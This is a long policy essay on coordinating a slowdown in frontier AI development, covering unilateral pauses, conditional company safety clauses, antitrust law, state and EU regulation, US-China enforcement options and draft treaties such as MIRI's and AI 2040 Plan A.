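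### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do so too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He sides with "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposed this position in *Against SURA*, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it against him.

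RogerDearnaley gives the best reply in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then reduce the chance of a good outcome by stopping while the others carry on. On those numbers, it could want safety and ask everyone to slow down, yet still refuse to stop alone.

However, RogerDearnaley's numbers don't include the chance that another company will win even if Anthropic continues, or the chance that others will slow down if Anthropic stops. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, stopping alone would be better only if it had at least a two-in-three chance of causing that slowdown. If Anthropic had only a one-in-three chance of winning, continuing would give a 67% chance of a good outcome,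 and stopping would be better if it had at least a 22% chance of causing the slowdown.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its stopping would influence them. Nobody has measured either. AI executives are poorly placed to judge how safe their own companies are by comparison, since almost all of them presumably believe theirs is among the safest. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Häggström would reasonably answer that by then it might be too late.

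### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written this reluctance to act alone into their safety policies. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company, in some circumstances, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or has lost its lead. A commenter quoted this wording under *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario on LessWrong.

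Such a clause limits a delay to the length of the company's lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead, it could stop for two months, then resume once its nearest rival had caught up. If the rival had the same clause, it would not have to stop either, because it would have no lead. Both companies would then have kept their promises and would continue development with the danger unresolved.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI has since changed its safety rules, so it may not respond this way today. If every company had a clause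 like this, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

The same kind of clause could also deter companies from breaking an agreement, because a breach would release everyone else, like the grim trigger in the repeated game. Conditional promises also make signing safer, because a company that keeps its word won't be left restraining itself alone.

Whether an agreement between companies lasts depends heavily on who decides that a member has broken it. Suppose five companies agree to a limit, and each has an independent 2% chance each month of being wrongly suspected of cheating. If suspicion of one company releases all of them, the agreement has a 70% chance of collapsing within a year even if nobody cheats. If the companies are released only when two are suspected in the same month, the chance falls below 5%, but a single real cheater could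 continue unpunished. A trusted auditor's finding would be a much better basis for releasing companies than suspicion alone.

The existing clauses also only let companies loosen their restraint. Clauses that committed a company to tighten it if its competitors promised to do the same would be more useful. For example, Anthropic could promise to extend its wait from 14 days to 60 as soon as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made the same promise. No company would have to go first, and each would know in advance what signing would achieve. But the companies would need legal advice before signing, because they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

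### When a joint limit becomes a cartel

US competition law is mostly based on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as automatically illegal, whatever the motive. A company can be fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

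A joint limit on AI research would have much in common with a cartel. If five developers agreed to cut the share of compute they use for capabilities research from two-thirds to 20%, each could save on research or sell more of its existing product without worrying that the others would release a better model. Customers would wait longer for improvements, a delay that safety campaigners want but a prosecutor could call harmful. A court might not treat a limit on research as an ordinary limit on output, since the companies could still serve as many customers as they liked. In that case, it would weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason.

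Companies probably couldn't defend the limit by arguing that it makes people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

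Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. EU law expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Both cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might endanger it. That difference could influence a prosecutor, but AI developers could not count on it.

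A company can legally slow down on its own, and rivals can follow, as long as they don't agree to do so. Even offering a deal in public may be risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. A chief executive who publicly promised to wait 60 days if named competitors did the same might worry about facing a similar case.

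Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The government can provide this support in several ways.

| Form of cover | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan | Customers and state governments can still sue |
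| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Milder treatment for registered joint research | Meant for companies doing research together, not agreeing to do less |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to meet a national defence need | Officials must find that a less restrictive agreement would not do |
| New law | An exemption, or a limit that companies must obey | Congress has to pass it |

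The third option is the most promising if Congress won't act. The government used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But using it to limit AI research would stretch a law meant mainly to increase production in an emergency, and opponents would probably challenge it in court.

Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices argued that government officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The Accord itself is unlikely to violate antitrust law, because hiring an auditor doesn't restrict competition. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a cap that would bind them all, which is much safer than agreeing on one in private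 because the courts protect joint petitions to the government.

An exemption could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If the five leading developers could jointly decide how fast AI should advance, they might choose a pace that suited their own products and require safeguards that newcomers could not afford. They might also exchange information about prices and customers. A government could reduce these risks by setting the limit itself and asking companies only for data. Exemptions often have expiry dates to prevent abuse, but regular reviews would suit a cap better because a known end date encourages cheating.

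### Karpf's case against self-regulation

In September, Dave Karpf objected to letting the industry set its own rules at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a similar suspicion in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

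Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks heavily. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

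The best answer to Karpf is that Amodei is also asking for laws that Anthropic could not revise. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the regulations. A company seeking only to protect itself would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic also gave something up in the six-week delay, which came after Karpf's article.

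Karpf's worry about independence stands until such a law exists. METR's unwelcome finding about Anthropic shows that an embedded evaluator can act independently, but the dropped check on compute and the job talks with one of METR's team support his concern. Karpf thinks the FTC could already be much more aggressive towards the industry. That would help with the harm AI products cause, but the FTC has no compute limit to enforce.

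### What domestic law adds

A law binds even companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and a company that obeys it is not colluding with its rivals. The EU and three US states already regulate frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, test models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
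| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audit. None of these laws caps compute, electricity or the pace of research. Anthropic supported several of the state laws but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

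The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European fine is more serious, since a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at that rate. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU market or withdraw it, which would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

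However, state laws could make a voluntary limit harder to abandon. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, secretly using a new model on the tenth day could become a legal violation. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain why. But SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that.

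Securities law gives Anthropic another reason to be honest now that it is a public company. If it falsely told investors that it had delayed pretraining, shareholders could sue and regulators could investigate. Neither would have a case if Anthropic openly ended the delay and started training.

SB 27, the California bill to cap the share of compute used for capabilities, would prevent a company that disliked its limit from releasing itself by pointing to a rival. Because the state would set the limit, developers would not need to trust one another's promises or ask for an antitrust exemption. They would have good reason to lobby over the number, as Britain did over cruisers.

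## How governments could punish violations and keep rivals inside

California could fine a company that exceeded the limit in SB 27, but no court can fine the United States or China. Under an international cap, each government would have to punish the other's breaches itself. It would do so only if punishment seemed less harmful to its own interests than letting the breach pass, and a rival that doubted it would act would be hard to deter. Governments would also have to persuade other countries to join, because chips and models can move to countries outside the cap.

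### Ways to respond to a breach

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the breach has already come to light.

| Response | Credibility | Cost to the punisher | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the limit too | High | Loses the safety the cap provided | Days |
| Stopping chip exports | Doubtful, given recent US sales to China | Lost sales and likely retaliation | A year or more |
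| Stopping exports of chip-making tools | Somewhat higher | Lost sales for a few firms | Several years |
| Wider trade sanctions | Low, except for a grave breach | Higher prices and lost exports | Months or years |
| Withdrawing shared computing or payments | High | Small | Days |
| Sabotage | Uncertain | Possible war | Hours to months |

A government could respond to a breach by letting its own companies exceed the limit too. The threat is credible because those companies would want to do so. The response can also be proportionate. If China used 500,000 H100-equivalents more than its limit for research, the United States could let its developers use another 500,000 until China complied. A government would be less hesitant to do this than to abandon the cap permanently.

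The threat is much stronger from the United States than from China. The United States has about seven times China's compute, so an unrestrained American industry would worry China more than the reverse. China would need another way to make the United States comply.

China has leverage in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. On 30 October 2025 Beijing paused its restrictions on exporting them. In return, Washington suspended a rule that stopped blacklisted Chinese companies from buying technology through unlisted subsidiaries, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). A cap is more likely to last if both countries can hurt each other like this. But the exchange also shows that a government may give up a technology restriction to get relief on something else.

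The wider the sanctions, the more they cost the country that imposes them. When trade talks stalled in 2025, American farmers missed out on billions of dollars of soybean sales to China, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes. A president would have to defend losses like these to voters who might never have heard of the training run that prompted the sanctions.

### Chips as a lever

Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply of AI chips depends on the two or three firms that make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Most AI chips are also made with a TSMC process that probably only two or three factories can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty. A handful of governments could therefore stop most of the supply.

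A chip embargo would punish a cheater slowly, because the cheater would keep the chips it already had. If foreign supplies stopped tomorrow, China would still have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 135 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Huawei's planned output of its 910C chip would add about 480,000 a year. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, China's share would fall from 10% to about 3.4% after one year and 1.1% after two. China would probably expand its own production, so the real fall would be smaller. An embargo could not stop a breach already under way, but it would be a serious threat to a country that expected a long contest.

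Stopping sales of chip-making tools takes longer to have an effect than stopping sales of chips, but the effect lasts longer. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many years. Scher and colleagues would therefore control sales of tools more tightly than sales of chips, even between members of their proposed treaty.

China is working to depend less on American chips, so that it would lose less if the supply stopped. Its drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the American restrictions, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, and the government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei products. Regulators have also told Chinese companies not to buy some Nvidia chips.

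Washington has also made its threat harder to believe. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it allowed sales of more powerful chips for a 25% share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). It gave another approval in May 2026, which a security expert called "a complete own goal" in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change in policy to fear of disrupting trade. That fear would be just as strong when Washington had to decide whether to punish a breach.

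### Salib and Goldstein's bargain

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a threat could work. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1 to either country, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both. Suppose also that a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and a deal has a 5% chance.

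| | China's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without throttling | 30% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Race with throttling | 10% | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Deal that fixes China in second place | 0% | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Deal that preserves today's odds | 30% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Deal on equal terms | 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

As long as China can race freely, it is better off racing than accepting second place. Throttling makes racing worse for China than any of the deals, so it might then accept even second place, though a government that cared about national standing could still refuse. A deal that preserved today's odds would be better for both countries than racing, with or without throttling. But the United States would rather keep throttling than offer equal terms, and a more effective threat gives it less reason to make concessions.

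Others would keep or tighten export controls whatever China did. Anthropic's paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* calls them "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying from American models. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, said of the December 2025 chip sales, "We are literally handing away our advantage." The best reason for keeping the controls is that if a deal collapsed, any chips already sold to China under it would stay there.

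But if the controls stayed in place whether or not China signed, its only gain from signing would be a lower risk of disaster. A better offer would be computing time in monitored data centres outside China. The United States could withdraw that access the day China broke the cap, but it could not take back chips it had sold.

Linking safety to trade carries its own risk. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept apart from economic competition so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips. If negotiators had traded compute limits for soybean purchases, a later dispute over soybeans could end the limits.

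### Countries that could offer a refuge

A cap that bound only the United States and China would make other countries more attractive to developers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has signed large AI deals with the United States despite American concern about its ties to China, The Cipher Brief reports. A Gulf state with cheap energy, plenty of money and no limit on training could host work that both countries had forbidden.

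The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule could have dealt with this. It let close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries. Companies there could buy more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict standards, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025. At the time, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland.

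The rule would have needed tightening to support a cap. It allowed an ordinary country about 50,000 H100s over three years, more than enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. An agreement could instead restrict chip supplies to sites that admit inspectors. Most governments would probably accept, because they want AI services and have little prospect of building a frontier model themselves.

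### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state tried to gain sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.

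Sabotage could work within hours, and it is the only response in the table that might stop a cheater from gaining a decisive lead. But it might not stop the project for long. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet worm to destroy many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

A government considering sabotage also has to know when to act. In the comments under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a similar scheme, the critic argues that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like a disputed verdict from a panel of experts. A government might wait too long for certainty, or attack a project that posed no threat.

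*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* defends the proposal, arguing that powerful states can deter one another, but that terrorists and other private groups cannot be reliably deterred and must be kept from acquiring large amounts of compute. The post also accepts that a state with superintelligence would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence to gain a monopoly on power, which it calls a high bar. That weakens the case for sabotage, because a country confident that its nuclear weapons would still protect it has less reason to risk war by bombing a rival's data centre. The threat of sabotage would be more believable against a small state than between the United States and China.

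### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues combine most of these measures in one draft agreement. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Smaller runs of at least 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement would also restrict research into better general-purpose AI algorithms or more efficient AI chips.

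The United States and China would form an executive council and decide by consensus, though they could add members later. A technical body would track chips. In an emergency, its director could change the compute limits immediately for up to 30 days. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and would update their registers every 90 days.

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making tools to non-members. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, a member could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project or seize its chips. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not annex territory.

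Leaving would also be much harder than leaving the Kyoto Protocol. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its chip clusters and chip-making tools. This would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving with them, but only if someone could make it comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

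The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the whole council agreed. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence agencies. Members should lose that veto, at least over inspections in their own countries.

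The draft's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards but too slow to stop a forbidden run. An accused country would have five days to explain itself, but a 1 GW site full of H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. Inspectors and monitoring equipment at declared sites would therefore have to catch the run as it started.

Both council members have nuclear weapons, so the threat of force is least convincing against them, although that is where it matters most. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to order limited strikes. They concede that there is no political will for the agreement today, and suggest building up to it in stages.

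### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike MIRI's draft, the plan lets AI keep advancing under a ceiling that both countries raise together.

Under Plan A, two countries would first take joint control of new chips and locate existing ones. They would then put the chips in licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan. Other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI produces.

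The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5% of its current stock, it would have about 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete two simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The countries would have to finish their safety work before then or before better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, whichever came first.

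To deter open breaches under Plan A, each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them. American data centres would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, and the chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this "mutually assured compute destruction" is the weakest part of the plan. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only if it accepted losing its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new AI-run industry to stop the United States from rebuilding. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike could therefore deter a country from punishing a breach.

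China would have particular reason to hesitate. Forethought reports that the plan gives the United States 35% of active compute in 2040 and China 20%. Both countries would also keep older chips in storage, divided roughly as they were before the deal, with 80% held by the United States and 8% by China. If the active chips were destroyed, only the stored ones would remain, and the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to about ten to one.

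The plan also makes a collapse more dangerous, because it holds back software while the stock of chips grows. Compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought would rather limit chips and allow slow progress in software, at least at first. That would make a breach less sudden, but software is easier than chips to leak to a hidden project.

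Disputes can also arise when neither country has broken the agreement. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make models learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, even though each country could cripple the other's economy. One of the planners replied that even this arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. That is a fair reply to someone who wants no agreement at all, but neither government is likely to give the other such power over its economy without clearer rules.

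Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a country a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

### Open weights, distillation and theft

A company releases an "open-weight" model by publishing the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then copy the model and train it further, and no government can recall it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. Their draft would allow people to keep using these models but would limit further training.

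That limit would be hard to enforce. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s can complete 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so they could reach the 10^23 limit in 73 days. The draft would not require monitoring of clusters of that size, so someone could break the limit without using a registered chip. *Plan A* would ban new open-weight models at the advanced level, though one of its planners thought the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

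Distillation lets an outsider benefit from a stronger model whose weights are secret. Suppose a developer collects a million of that model's answers, each 5,000 tokens long, and uses them to train its own model, which has 100 billion parameters active per token. Training on the answers once would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Sixteen H100s could do it in under six days.

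Distillation helps a follower catch up more than overtake, and the follower still needs a good model to start from. Companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and limiting how many questions each customer asks. They could also keep their strongest models private, but that would widen the gap between what their employees and the public can use.

An outsider that steals a model gets all of it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Under *Plan A*, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model would take decades. A cap makes security against theft more important, because a stolen model saves the thief a training run that the agreement would have forbidden.

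### If only the United States slows down

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers rely on distilling and stealing American models. But Chinese developers could continue on their own until they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might reach the American level only about six months after a US pause began.

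The two claims are compatible because China could slow down and still catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead at eight months, and the table shows how long a lead of that size would last.

| China's pace, compared with today's frontier | If the United States stops | If the United States slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| 60% | 13 months | 6 years 8 months |
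| 50% | 16 months | The lead does not shrink |

A moderate slowdown could therefore preserve most of the American lead if Chinese progress depends heavily on American work, but otherwise the lead would disappear in little more than a year. Nobody has measured this dependence well. The United States could start with a modest limit and track its lead, but it would need to decide in advance how small a lead it would tolerate.

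### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but that the two countries could cooperate on the most dangerous risks. In *AI Safety* (2026), Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement of any kind.

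The White House afterwards announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements cannot be enforced or verified and would not restrain either country's development. She compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to prevent misunderstandings. A hotline could also help a future cap, because a government could ask about a suspicious training run before retaliating.

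Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen added no arms-control commitments.

In official statements, China supports AI safety but opposes restrictions on its technology. In its account of the September meeting, it said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also called for human control, but opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Thorbecke reports that shortly before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

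The Cold War precedent may not reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist reminded a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." China could sign a mutual limit without contradicting its public statements, but would find it much harder to sign one that left American export controls unchanged.

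Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. The two countries could share warnings through the incident channel, but neither has agreed to any brakes.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could keep a binding limit out of the text.
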